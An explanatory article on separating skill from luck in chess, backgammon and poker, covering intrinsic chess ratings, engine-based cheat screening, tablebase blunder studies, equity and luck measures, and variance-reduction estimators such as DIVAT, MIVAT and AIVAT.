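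Regan and colleagues compared the intrinsic ratings of 31 strong players at the 2011 Canadian Open, which are based on their moves, with ratings based on their results in the event. The intrinsic ratings varied more, with a standard deviation of 218 points, compared with 157 for the results-based ratings. One player was rated 2595 by results but only 2154 by moves, and another was rated 2260 by results and 2715 by moves.

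The strongest argument for scoring moves is therefore that the scores provide different information from game results. They don't depend on whether an opponent later blundered, and they let an evaluator compare players who never met or who lived before Elo ratings existed. Regan rates Paul Morphy's 59 most important games, from the nineteenth century, at 2344, and José Raúl Capablanca's play at New York in 1927 at 2936.

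Those comparisons need an engine that deserves its authority. Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka, at the depth they used, played at about 2650 to 2700, no better than the strongest players in their sample. Stronger engines have since reduced this problem without removing it. Regan's 2025 model includes an allowance for prediction error, which stays between 0.04 and 0.05 for most players but rises above 0.07 at a rating of 2800. The notes treat this as a sign that the engine's values lose some authority for the best players, and they expect the model to lose much of its ability to tell players apart above about 3100. (Rankings by an engine weaker than the players raise further problems.)

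### Whether ratings have inflated

In 1981 Karpov led the world rankings with a rating of 2695. Thirty years later, 45 players had ratings of 2700 or more. Many people concluded that ratings had inflated, so that a given rating meant less skill than before. Game results alone can't settle this, because the Elo system predicts results only from the differences between players' ratings, and adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would leave those differences the same.

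Intrinsic ratings provide a fixed standard for comparing players from different eras. If ratings had inflated, players rated 2600 in the 1970s should have chosen better moves than those rated 2600 in the 2000s. Regan and Haworth found almost no difference: after smoothing, the sensitivity of 2600-rated players was 0.087 in 1976–1979, 0.087 in 1991–1994 and 0.089 in 2006–2009. For 2300-rated players it was 0.116, 0.117 and 0.111, a slight improvement. They concluded that there had been "little or no" inflation and perhaps some deflation.

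Regan and colleagues then examined 57,610 games from nearly all tournaments since 1971 in which the players' average rating was at least 2500. The average error at a given rating level didn't rise over time, as it would have if ratings had inflated. They also showed that the number of master-level players grew along the smooth curve biologists use to model animal populations with limited resources. This is weaker evidence against inflation, since steady inflation could also produce a smooth curve.

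Modern players might look stronger only because they memorize engine-checked openings. The researchers answered this objection by saying that they were measuring the quality of the moves, however the player came to know them. They also plotted moves 17 to 32 separately, where memorized openings should matter less, and still saw no general rise in errors.

This work covers ratings up to 2011. Concern has since shifted toward deflation, especially after the pandemic, when official ratings stood still while young players kept improving. In 2023 the International Chess Federation (FIDE) and the statistician Jeff Sonas proposed changes to the rating system that *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, 2023) describes as a massive overhaul.

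### Screening for cheats

A player who secretly consults an engine will make unusually good moves, so the same model can help catch cheats. Regan, a computer scientist and international master, resisted requests to work on computer chess until a cheating allegation at the 2006 world championship, according to *Doing Science Faithfully* (2026).

Regan (2025), in *Arbiters Corner April 2025*, describes a two-stage procedure that begins with a quick screening of every player in a tournament. The screening counts how often each player agreed with the engine and how many centipawns the player lost, and compares both with what is normal for the player's rating. The resulting score uses the scale of 100 coin flips, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. A score of 65 should occur naturally in about one in 750 players. Such a score calls for some extra attention from officials, but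 two honest players at a large event could easily reach it.

The second stage uses the full model to work out how well someone with the player's rating should have done in the positions the player faced. This takes hours of computing per game. Most often, it shows that the positions were more forcing than usual, so good moves were easier to find. Many suspicious scores then fall back into the normal range.

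Two games played before computers existed show why this stage is needed. In 1889 Weiss matched a modern engine on 26 moves in a row against Burille, and in a game from 1857 Morphy had a perfect run of ten. Haworth and colleagues report that simple counts of matching moves would make these games look suspicious, but that they do not look suspicious under the full model because their positions were unusually forcing.

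The full test reports a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations by which a player outperformed expectations. Under FIDE's rules, a score of 2.50 can support a case that also has other evidence, but a case based on statistics alone needs about 5.00. The threshold is high because cheating is rare. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) gives the example of a *z*-score of 3.54, which an honest player would reach about once in 5,000 tests. In face-to-face chess, perhaps one player in 10,000 cheats. A group of 10,000 players would therefore include about one cheat and two honest players with a score that high. Even if the test never missed a cheat, only about one in three players with such a score would be guilty.

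Regan estimates that up to one in 50 online players cheats. At that rate, 10,000 players would include 200 cheats and still only about two honest players with such a score, so an accusation based on the score would be right about 99 percent of the time.

A normal score doesn't prove that a player is innocent either. After Carlsen cast suspicion on the American grandmaster Hans Niemann in 2022, tournament organizers asked Regan to examine Niemann's recent games. TIME reports that Regan found the play within the expected range for Niemann's rating but did not treat this as exoneration. If a strong player gets help with only one or two critical moves, their average score barely changes, so the cheating is hard to detect.

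### Endgames with known answers

All these methods rely on an engine's estimates. Endgames with few pieces allow a stricter test, because programmers have solved them by working backward from finished positions, such as checkmates, until they knew the result of every position under perfect play. The resulting database is called a tablebase.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses a tablebase to judge moves in positions with up to six pieces. It counts a move as a blunder only if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. An engine might score one winning move 200 centipawns higher than another, but neither is an error by this standard. The data include 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by top players in international tournaments.

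The study measured a position's difficulty by its "blunder potential", the number of possible blunders divided by the number of legal moves. If 9 of 10 legal moves are blunders, the blunder potential is 0.9, and a player choosing at random would blunder 90% of the time. Real players blundered much less often. In a simple model that captured the general pattern, amateurs were about 15 times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder, and top players were about 100 times as likely.

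Raw error rates can easily mislead because they depend on the difficulty of the positions. With a blunder potential of *β*, a player who is *k* times as likely to choose each safe move as each blunder will blunder at a rate of *β* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*β*). On these figures, when half the moves are blunders, an amateur blunders 0.5 / (15 − 7) = 6.3 percent of the time and a top player about 1 percent. When nine moves in ten are blunders, the rates are 37.5 percent and 8.3 percent. An evaluator who compared the top player in the harder positions with the amateur in the easier ones would wrongly conclude that the amateur was better.

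Anderson and colleagues found that the difficulty of a position predicted blunders better than the players' ratings or the time left on the clock. Among amateurs, a 0.2 increase in blunder potential raised the error rate more than an extra 600 rating points lowered it. That is a large gap in skill, since a player rated 1800 will almost always beat one rated 1200. They then tried to predict individual blunders in a sample where half the decisions were blunders, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Blunder potential alone gave 73 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for the two players' ratings and 53 percent for the time left. The full set of difficulty measures gave 75 percent, and adding ratings and time didn't improve it.

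Skill still matters. When the researchers looked at 25 common positions one at a time, which held difficulty constant, a player's rating predicted blunders with 62 percent accuracy. A small advantage on each move also adds up over a game. The study's comparison of skill with difficulty depends on how much each happened to vary in the sample, and endgames in very fast amateur games may not resemble other decisions. A single mistake is weak evidence of a player's skill, and an evaluator who compares players' error rates needs to know how hard their decisions were.

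Counting available blunders is only a rough guide to difficulty. A player with one safe move may find it at once if it is an obvious recapture. The study found a few common positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Thinking time doesn't solve the problem, since players who spent longer on a move were more likely to get it wrong, presumably because they took longer when they found the decision hard.

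Regan and Biswas proposed measuring difficulty by how much the engine's values change as it searches deeper. A move that looks good in a shallow search but bad in a deeper one is a trap, like a tempting wrong answer in an exam. Regan's current model gives some weight to the values from shallow searches, but in 2024 Regan still listed better measurement of difficulty as work to be done.

### Setting problems for the opponent

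Centipawn loss is calculated as if the opponent will reply as well as the engine can, so it can penalize a good decision against a human. Suppose a player in a theoretically drawn position has two moves. One is a quiet move that keeps the value at 0.00, after which the opponent will go wrong and lose only 5 percent of the time and draw otherwise. The player's expected score with that move is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525 points.

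The other move sets a trap. If the opponent finds the right reply, the value falls to −0.40 and the player can expect to score 0.45. But the reply is hard to see, so 30 percent of opponents will miss it and lose. The expected score is therefore 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.615. This makes the trap the better choice, even though it counts as a loss of 40 centipawns and the quiet move counts as perfect.

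A tablebase would avoid this mistake if both moves still led to a draw with perfect play. But it would rate them as equal, so the player would get no credit for choosing the one more likely to win. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a softer definition of a blunder, under which a player can err by choosing the less challenging of two drawing moves. Applying that definition requires an estimate of how often human opponents go wrong in each position, which a tablebase doesn't provide.

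The omission probably matters most for strong players. Lichess notes that they put more pressure on their opponents, which creates complicated positions and leads to mistakes on both sides. A player who does this well may win more games while losing more centipawns. Regan concedes that intrinsic ratings may overweight accuracy and underweight the challenge a player creates. Anderson and colleagues left open whether stronger players steer their opponents toward positions with more possible mistakes.

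## Equity and decision errors in poker and backgammon

Unlike chess, backgammon has known odds. Most of its uncertainty comes from two dice, so an evaluator can measure the luck as well as the quality of the decisions.

In backgammon, each player moves 15 checkers around a board and then off it, according to the dice. An ordinary win earns 1 point, a gammon (when the loser hasn't taken off any checkers) earns 2, and a backgammon, an even heavier defeat, earns 3. Players can also raise the stakes with a doubling cube. One player offers to double, and the other must accept or concede the game at the current stake.

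### Pricing the moves and the dice

GNU Backgammon, a free program that plays and analyzes the game, defines the equity of a position as its expected value. For example, a player might have a 50 percent chance of winning an ordinary game, a 10 percent chance of winning a gammon, a 35 percent chance of losing an ordinary game and a 5 percent chance of losing a gammon. Ignoring the doubling cube, the equity is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.35 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = +0.25 points.

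Programs estimate these chances with neural networks or, more slowly, with a rollout. In a rollout, the program plays the position to the end many times with different dice, choosing the moves for both sides. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025) estimates that choosing a single move this way takes about a million simulated decisions.

The equity error of a move is the equity of the best available play minus the equity of the play chosen. The luck of a roll is the equity after it, assuming the best play, minus the average of that equity over all possible rolls. In *A Measure of Luck*, Zare (2000) gives the example of a player with an equity of +0.3 who rolls well and could reach +0.5, but blunders and gets only +0.4. The luck of the roll was +0.2, and the equity error was 0.1.

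Luck has to be measured from the average value of the possible rolls, not from the program's valuation of the position before the roll. In a second article, Zare (2000) imagines a program that values a position at +0.2, although it values half of the possible rolls at +1 and the other half at −1. Measured from +0.2, a good roll counts as +0.8 of luck and a bad one as −1.2, so the player appears to be unlucky on average. Measured from the average of the rolls, which is zero, the two kinds of roll count as +1 and −1 and cancel out. GNU Backgammon also measures luck from the average, according to the *Luck analysis* page of its manual, and marks any roll that gains more than 0.6 as very lucky.

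Every change in equity during a game comes from either a roll or an error, so together they account for the whole result:

final result − starting equity = net luck + net skill.

Net skill is the opponent's total errors minus the player's own. If a player gives up 0.2 points through bad moves and the opponent gives up 0.5, the player's net skill is +0.3. If the game started from an even position, the player's luck was +0.7 if they won by one point, or −1.3 if they lost by one.

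Zare points out the odd consequence that strong players are lucky more often than weak ones. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and one player's net skill is always +0.2, then that player's luck is +0.8 in every win and −1.2 in every loss. Since luck averages zero, the player must win, and so be lucky, 60 percent of the time.

*Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (freerangestats.info, 2016) used eXtreme Gammon, a commercial program, to analyze about 650 of the blogger's own online matches. Luck alone identified the winner 97.9 percent of the time, the difference in error rates did so 65.0 percent of the time, and the two together did so 99.7 percent of the time. The combined figure is close to 100 because luck and skill add up to the result by definition in the equation above. Luck alone did almost as well because the players' errors nearly matched, so the dice accounted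 for most of the difference between winning and losing. Differences in errors matter more over hundreds of matches, because the luck averages out.

For a single match, GNU Backgammon prints a luck-adjusted result, which is the actual result minus the player's own luck plus the opponent's. Shaw (2015), in *Wrong luck adjusted result on Grandmaster analysis*, explained the calculation to a user who had lost a match and thought the figure must be a mistake. A loss counts as −50 percentage points. The user's luck was −12.3 and the winner's was +35.7, so the adjusted result was −50 + 12.3 + 35.7 = −2.0. The winner had played only slightly better, and nearly all of the victory was luck.

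### What an error rate leaves out

To rate a player, programs divide total errors by the number of decisions, but they count decisions differently. GNU Backgammon's *Checker play statistics* divides a player's checker errors by the number of moves on which the player had a choice, whereas an older program, Snowie, divides by the total number of moves by both players. According to GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating*, the program's error rates averaged 1.4 times Snowie's over about 300 matches. eXtreme Gammon multiplies the average loss per decision by 500 to give a Performance Rating, so a player who loses an average of 0.01 per decision scores 5. Lower ratings are better, and world-class players stay below 5.

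Averages of this kind can also rank players in the wrong order. Zare compares a player who makes one error of 0.03, followed by three forced moves, with one who plays the first move perfectly and then makes three errors of 0.02. The first player's error rate is 0.03 per unforced move and the second's is 0.015, but the second gave up twice as much equity.

Error rates also vary with match length. *Normalizing Errors* reports that one player's rate over 227 matches was 1.71 thousandths of a point per move in one-point matches and between 3.4 and 3.7 in longer ones. His opponents' rates were also lower by almost half in one-point matches. Players don't double in a one-point match and gammons don't count, so there are presumably fewer chances to make a mistake.

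Whether a play is an error can depend on the format. In 2022 Zdenek Zizka, twice winner of the Ultimate Backgammon Championship, played a money game against eXtreme Gammon each day until he made an error larger than 0.05. *PureTD* (2026) examines a position from the series in which he rolled a double five and ran with his rear checkers instead of attacking. By the program's analysis, running won more often than attacking (70.9 percent against 67.9), won more gammons and lost fewer. It would have been the better play by 0.103 without the doubling cube and by 0.090 in a one-point match, but with the cube it was an error of 0.067.

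Error rates are also noisy, because the dice still determine which problems a player faces. Madsen (2025), in *Confidence intervals for PR*, calculated how much his own rating would vary. His errors had a standard deviation of 0.038, or 19 on the Performance Rating scale, and a match to 17 points gives each player about 230 decisions. The margin of error is therefore 1.96 × 19 / √230, or about ±2.5 rating points. A player whose true rating is 5 could easily score 3 in one such match and 7 in the next. Madsen needed nearly 70,000 decisions to estimate his own rating as 5.26 ± 0.14.

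### When the program is the standard

Analyzing more decisions won't correct errors in the program's equities. Zare objects that a program used as the reference will rate its own play as perfect and favor players whose style resembles its own. According to GNU Backgammon's manual, if the program's setting with no lookahead analyzes a game between itself and a setting that looks two turns further ahead, the analysis will suggest that the weaker setting is the favorite.

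Zare tried both kinds of measurement on a one-point match between Snowie and another program, Jellyfish. Snowie's most thorough setting found errors by Jellyfish worth 0.98 percentage points of winning chances, and errors by its own faster setting worth 0.17. By that count, Snowie played better by about 0.8 percentage points. But Jellyfish won, and its luck came to +0.865 on the scale where a win is +1. Subtracting the luck from the result leaves +0.135, so by this measure Jellyfish played better by about 6.8 percentage points.

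For this one match, Zare thought the biased error count was probably closer to the truth, because a lot of noise remained after subtracting the estimated luck. Over a long series, that noise would average out but the bias in the error count would remain. Veldhuizen (2025) advised GNU Backgammon users that the default luck analysis, which doesn't look ahead, is quite inaccurate, and that a deeper analysis narrows the gap between the two measures but doesn't eliminate it.

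Checking the programs themselves takes a lot of computing. In a 2012 study on eXtreme Gammon's *Independent Studies* page, Michael Depreli ran several programs through 500 money games and used rollouts of at least 1,296 trials each to settle more than 5,000 decisions on which they disagreed. eXtreme Gammon 2 made about half as much error as the previous version at the same setting. Depreli also used eXtreme Gammon 2 for the rollouts, which may have biased the results in its favor, and a mistake that all the programs shared would not have appeared as a disagreement.

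### All-in equity

Poker players do a similar calculation when somebody has bet every chip. Suppose two players each put in 100 big blinds (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet, and the usual unit for stakes) before any shared cards appear. One has two aces and the other has two kings. There is nothing left to decide, and the aces will win about 82 percent of the time. All-in equity is a player's share of the pot minus what the player put in, a formula that Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, also use. For the aces it is

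0.82 × 200 − 100 = +64 big blinds.

A player who keeps all-in-adjusted records enters +64 for the aces, or −64 for the kings, whichever hand wins. The actual result for the aces is +100 or −100, so the difference due to luck is +36 when they win and −164 when they lose. This difference averages zero, because 0.82 × 36 equals 0.18 × 164.

This adjustment removes only the luck that came after the last bet. Being dealt aces when an opponent has kings is also luck, and if the two players had swapped cards, they would have swapped adjusted results. A player who is dealt kings against aces several times in a month will have a poor adjusted record without having made a mistake.

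The adjusted figure also doesn't show whether the player with kings was right to call. That player couldn't see the opponent's aces and had to consider every hand the opponent might have bet with, which poker players call the opponent's range. Suppose the player must pay 100 to call the opponent's bet of 100, and ignore the compulsory bets. Folding is worth zero, so calling is right if the kings win more than half the time against the whole range.

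The evaluator can count the opponent's possible hands. If the player holds two kings, the opponent can hold two aces in six ways, the other two kings in one, two queens in six, and an ace and a king in eight. The player's kings win about 18 percent of the time against aces, 50 percent against kings, 82 percent against queens and 69 percent against ace-king. Averaging these percentages, weighted by the number of ways, gives the value of the call.

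| Hands on which the opponent would bet everything | Ways to hold them | Kings' share of the pot | Value of calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aces | 6 | 18% | −64 |
| Aces or kings | 7 | 23% | −55 |
| Aces, kings or queens | 13 | 50% | 0 |
| Aces, kings, queens or ace-king | 21 | 57% | +14 |

In every row, the caller who is shown aces gets an adjusted result of −64, although the call is a serious mistake against the most cautious opponent and clearly right against the loosest one. To judge the call, the evaluator needs to know how the opponent plays, which is slow to learn in poker because players who fold or win without a call don't have to show their cards.

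### A baseline for hidden cards

Before developing DIVAT, Billings and Kan's group at the University of Alberta tried the face-up benchmark that Zinkevich and colleagues reject, and found it unreliable. Under this benchmark, for example, a player with the second-best possible hand was supposed to fold whenever the opponent held the best one and raise otherwise. The benchmark also favored cautious players. Folding break-even hands early won them no more money, but they reached the last round with a middling hand less often and so faced that impossible standard less often.

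DIVAT, the Ignorant Value Assessment Tool (the D is for Darse Billings), uses the hidden cards more sparingly. It covers two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, and it treats each round of betting separately:

1. Rank each player's hand from 0 to 1 against all the hands an opponent could hold, ignoring the earlier betting.
2. Use those ranks to work out a baseline, the betting that two straightforward players would produce if they bet strong hands, folded weak ones and never bluffed.
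3. With both hands now visible, calculate the players' equity after the baseline betting and after the betting that took place.
4. Score the difference, and add up the scores over all rounds and hands.

The folding rule in step 2 starts from a standard result for the last round of betting. If the pot is 8 and the opponent bets 2, the player should fold 2 / (8 + 2) = 20 percent of hands. A bluff then wins 8 a fifth of the time and loses 2 otherwise, so on average it gains 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0. If the player folded more often, the opponent could profit by bluffing with any hand. DIVAT folds the weakest fifth of hands in this case, and somewhat more in the middle rounds.

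Billings and Kan work through a hand in which Alfred has the ace and king of clubs and Betty has the seven and six of hearts. The first three shared cards give Alfred a pair of kings, and the last shared card gives Betty a straight. She wins 11 small bets, the betting unit for the first two rounds.

| Latest cards | Alfred's chance of winning | Baseline betting | Actual betting | Score for Alfred |
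|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private cards | 60% | 2 small bets each | 3 each | +0.207 |
| First three shared cards | 76% | 1 each | 2 each | +0.527 |
| Fourth shared card | 91% | Alfred bets, Betty folds | Betty calls | +0.727 |
| Last shared card | 0% | 4 each | 4 each | 0 |

Alfred comes out ahead by about 1.46 small bets, although he lost 11. His losses on the last card don't count against him, since two straightforward players with those hands would have bet the same amount.

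The largest score in the table is the most debatable. Betty had to pay 2 to win 12, and 4 of the 44 unseen cards would have made her a winner, so the call was worth (4/44) × 14 − 2 = −0.727. But if Alfred had been betting without a pair, any six or seven might have won for her too. With ten winning cards, the call would have been worth (10/44) × 14 − 2 = +1.18. DIVAT chooses its baseline without looking at the opponent's cards, but it uses those cards to score any departure from the baseline. A single score can therefore be unfair, and the method relies on such unfairness averaging out.

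All-in equity has a simpler version of this problem because it ignores later betting. A player who needs one more heart for a flush may win only 20 percent of the time, but can collect several extra bets when the heart arrives and fold at little cost when it doesn't. Billings and Kan's preferred version of DIVAT therefore plays out the remaining cards with baseline betting, which lowers Alfred's score to 1.19. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this version is right on average.

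### What DIVAT found

Billings and Kan first tested two programs, one that always called and one that always raised. Neither ever folded, so their true difference in skill was zero. After 100,000 hands, one was ahead by 0.026 small bets per hand, while the DIVAT estimate of the difference was 0.0009.

DIVAT greatly reduced the number of hands needed to compare more realistic programs. In one pairing, the stronger program's advantage was about 0.11 small bets per hand. Establishing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 7,260 hands by counting money and about 1,200 with DIVAT.

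In a 7,030-hand match between the professional Gautam Rao and a program called PsOpti1, Rao won 0.048 small bets per hand. DIVAT attributed less than a quarter of that, 0.011, to better play. It also showed that Rao could improve his play before the shared cards appeared, where he was losing 0.08 per hand because he folded about 16 percent of his hands and gave up his compulsory bet each time. He made up for this loss in the next betting round.

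Splitting the score by round can mislead, however. The program Vexbot lost 0.032 small bets per hand in the betting round after the first three shared cards, when it raised wildly, and gained 0.070 in the last round. Billings and Kan concluded that the early raises made Vexbot's hands look strong, so its later bluffs succeeded. An evaluator who scored only the early round would have judged those raises to be mistakes, although they were part of a profitable plan.

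DIVAT's baseline never bluffs, so a player who followed it would be easy to beat. This matters less when comparing two players, because both are measured against the same baseline. When Billings and Kan made its folding rule looser or tighter on the fourth shared card, the estimate of Rao's advantage stayed between 0.0105 and 0.0134. They compare this to using a crooked stick to find out which of two objects is longer. DIVAT estimates the difference between two players but doesn't show how close either came to the best possible play.

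### Scoring against an equilibrium

Poker programs called solvers provide a much better reference. A solver approximates an equilibrium strategy and estimates each action's expected value against an opponent who also plays that way, averaged over the opponent's range of possible hands. The evaluator subtracts the value of the chosen action from that of the best one, as in backgammon.

Several actions often tie for best, which complicates the analysis. In the earlier example of the last round, with 8 in the pot and a bet of 2, the player facing the bet may hold a hand that beats only a bluff. At equilibrium, one in six of the opponent's bets is a bluff, so calling wins 10 a sixth of the time and loses 2 otherwise, for an average of (1/6) × 10 − (5/6) × 2 = 0. Folding is also worth 0, so neither choice loses equity. But a player who always folds such hands gives the opponent a reason to bluff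 more.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that an equilibrium player would never take and that loses value against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is taking an action that is part of the equilibrium strategy, but too often or too rarely.

In rock-paper-scissors, every mistake is a frequency mistake. The equilibrium strategy is to play each throw a third of the time. Against an opponent who does so, someone who always plays rock wins, loses and draws equally often, for an average of zero, so no single throw counts as an error. But an opponent who notices the habit can play paper and win every game.

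A player loses less when the imbalance is smaller. Billings and Kan describe a player who chooses paper 40 percent of the time and rock and scissors 30 percent each. An opponent who always plays scissors will gain an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game, but is even easier to exploit than the first player.

For the same reason, playing against a fixed equilibrium program can't reveal frequency mistakes. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark measures only expected-value mistakes, because its program doesn't adapt to the opponent. A player could break even against it over a million hands and still lose heavily to an opponent who noticed and exploited their frequency mistakes.

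Finding frequency mistakes takes many decisions of the same kind. If the right rate of bluffing in some situation is 10 percent, a player who bluffs there once has done nothing wrong. Even three bluffs in ten hands are weak evidence, since a player with the correct rate will bluff at least that often about 7 percent of the time. Thirty in a hundred would be hard to explain by chance, but the same cards and betting rarely recur that often, so an evaluator has to group similar situations. Players' own explanations are a poor substitute. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) notes that human examples mostly present a single action as correct, and that language models can discuss poker fluently while missing the required frequencies.

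Solver scores also don't depend on how the opponent actually plays. If the opponent in the earlier example bluffed half the time instead of one time in six, calling would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = +4, and folding would be a large mistake. Against someone who never bluffed, calling would lose 2. The solver scores both calling and folding as zero against either opponent. It can even penalize an action that the equilibrium strategy never uses but that wins more from a particular weak opponent. To judge such a play, the evaluator must estimate the opponent's habits from what the player had seen by then, which may have been only a few dozen hands.

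## Subtracting luck from results

The main weakness of scoring decisions is that errors in the reference bias the score. Correcting a result for luck avoids this problem. As the 0.6 bet showed, the corrected result is right on average even when the evaluator's values are crude or backward, as long as the odds are known.

### A coin and some bad guesses

Suppose an agent scores +11 when a fair coin lands heads and −9 when it lands tails. Its average score per flip is 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = +1. Each result is 10 away from that average, so the standard deviation is 10.

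The value function here is a guess at how good each side of the coin is for the agent. The evaluator adds the average guess to the result and subtracts the guess for the side that came up. With guesses of +6 for heads and −6 for tails, the average guess is 0, so the result for heads changes from 11 to 11 − 6 = 5, and the result for tails changes from −9 to −9 + 6 = −3. The table shows the results for other guesses. Its last column uses the earlier rule of thumb that an average should be two standard errors from zero.

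| Guesses for heads and tails | Heads becomes | Tails becomes | Average | Standard deviation | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +11 | −9 | +1 | 10 | 400 |
| +6 and −6 | +5 | −3 | +1 | 4 | 64 |
| −5 and +5 | +16 | −14 | +1 | 15 | 900 |
| +10 and −10 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

A poor evaluator makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The evaluator in the third row wrongly scores tails as the good side, which more than doubles the number of flips needed, but the average is still +1.

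Even rough guesses can reduce the noise. If the evaluator guesses +*a* for heads and −*a* for tails, the standard deviation becomes the distance between *a* and 10. Any *a* between 0 and 20 therefore reduces the noise, and an *a* of either 5 or 15 halves it. Adding 100 to both the heads and tails guesses changes nothing, because the average guess also rises by 100, so only the difference between the two guesses matters.

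Davidson, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Baseline*, give the general formula for control variates. Take a result *X* and some other quantity *Y* from the same game whose true average is known. The corrected result is

*X* + *c* × (*Y* − average of *Y*),

where *c* is any fixed number. With the best choice of *c*, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) falls to 1 − *ρ*² of its original size, where *ρ* is the correlation between *X* and *Y*. A correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance, but a correlation of 0.9 removes 81 percent, so the evaluator needs about a fifth as many games.

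Because the formula squares the correlation, a value function that is reliably backward is as useful as an accurate one, provided that the evaluator notices. Multiplying the guesses of −5 and +5 by −2 turns them into the perfect +10 and −10, but the evaluator has to learn the multiplier from a set of games. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that estimating it from the same games it corrects introduces a bias, which disappears as the sample grows.

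### Why the correction averages zero

In a real game, many chance events follow one another, and the players' decisions affect which ones occur. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the correction still works. Let *h* stand for everything that has happened so far, *e* for the next chance event, *p*(*e*) for its known probability and *V* for the value function. The correction for that event is

[the sum of *p*(*e*′) × *V*(*h*, *e*′) over every possible event *e*′] − *V*(*h*, *e*).

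Each correction is the average value of what could have happened minus the value of what did happen. The corrected result is the actual result plus the sum of all corrections during the game.

The proof has three steps:

1. Fix the history *h*. The first part of the correction is then the same number whichever event occurs. The second part varies, but its average, weighted by the probabilities, is exactly the first part. The correction therefore averages zero at that point in the game.
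2. The same is true at every other point the game can reach. The players' decisions change how often the game reaches each point, but any weighted average of zeros is zero.
3. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so all the corrections together also average zero. The corrected result has the same average as the actual one.

The argument requires *p* to be correct, because Step 1 uses the evaluator's probabilities in the first part and the real frequencies in the second, and the two parts cancel only if the probabilities match the frequencies. It doesn't require *V* to be accurate or assume anything about how the players think.

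Zinkevich and colleagues also proved the converse. Any estimate that is right on average, however the unknown players behave, is equivalent to a correction of this form with some value function. Finding a better unbiased estimate therefore means finding a better *V*. The best possible *V* is the true expected result from each point in the game, and a *V* close to it gives nearly the lowest possible variance. Even the best *V* leaves some noise, because it can't remove the luck in choices with unknown probabilities.

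In an early test, which took its values from DIVAT, an expert played a poker program that he already knew how to beat. After 500 hands, his winnings were weak evidence that he was the better player, because a break-even player would do that well 23 percent of the time. When his winnings were corrected for luck, that chance fell below 0.01 percent.

### Learning the values from old games

Billings designed DIVAT's values by hand for one form of poker, and they don't carry over to others. White and Bowling, in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, showed how to learn a value function from records of earlier games. Their method, MIVAT, describes each situation with a few numbers, such as the size of the pot and each player's chance of beating a random hand. It combines these numbers using the weights that make the corrected results vary least.

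White and Bowling fitted the weights to 450,000 hands and tested them on 50,000 others. In two-player limit poker, MIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 58 percent, nearly matching the 61 percent that DIVAT achieved on the same hands. It also worked in two forms of poker that had no such correction before, reducing the standard deviation by 23 percent in two-player no-limit poker, where players can bet any amount they have, and by 18 percent in six-player limit poker. With these reductions, the same precision takes about 41 percent fewer hands in the no-limit game and about 33 percent fewer in the six-player game.

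MIVAT sets the value of a position just before a deal to the average of its values after each possible deal, so that luck averages zero. Zare recommended the same approach for dice.

A learned value function can still be a poor one. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, applied White and Bowling's method to 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit poker. The standard error fell only from 8.8 to 8.5 big blinds per 100 hands. They blame overfitting, which means that the weights captured accidents of the training hands that didn't recur in the others. (They also show why an evaluator must fix the value function before seeing the games it will correct.)

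### Correcting for a program's own randomness

Luck in poker comes from players' random choices as well as from the cards. A program that bluffs at random may happen to bluff when its opponent's hand is too strong to fold. MIVAT leaves this luck in the result because it corrects only for the cards.

But the proof works for any event with known probabilities, and Zinkevich and colleagues pointed out that these events can include an agent's own choices. Human players can't say exactly how often they would bluff in a given situation, but a program calculates the probability of each action before picking one. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) used these probabilities in *AIVAT*, short for "action-informed value assessment tool".

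Suppose a program bets 25 percent of the time in some situation and otherwise checks, and the value function assigns +8 to betting and 0 to checking. The average value is 0.25 × 8 = +2. If the program bets, the correction is 2 − 8 = −6, and if it checks, the correction is 2 − 0 = +2. The corrections average 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × 2 = 0. The program gets no credit when its random number generator picks the more profitable action.

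AIVAT also averages over the private cards that the program could have held. Suppose the program bets in the last round and the opponent calls with a hand that beats only a bluff. The program wins 20 if it has a strong hand and loses 20 if it is bluffing. Under its strategy, it gets to this point with a strong hand twice as often as with a bluff. The opponent couldn't see the program's cards, so it would have called either way. AIVAT therefore starts from (2/3) × 20 − (1/3) × 20 = +6.7, whichever hand the program held.

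For a finished game *z*, the full formula is

AIVAT(*z*) = [Σ *π*(*z*′) × *v*(*z*′)] / [Σ *π*(*z*′)] + Σ *k*.

The first two sums cover every game *z*′ that would have looked the same to the opponent, with the program holding different private cards. The result of each is *v*(*z*′), and *π*(*z*′) is the probability that the deck and the program's strategy would produce it. There is one correction *k* for each deal and for each of the program's choices:

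*k* = average value before the event − average value after it.

Both averages also cover all the private cards the program could have held at that point.

The proof needs one extra step because nobody knows the opponent's probabilities. The opponent has the same information in all the games that the formula groups together, and so would take any given action with the same probability in each. That unknown probability multiplies every term in the top and bottom of each fraction, so it cancels. Only known probabilities remain, and the corrections average zero for the same reason as before.

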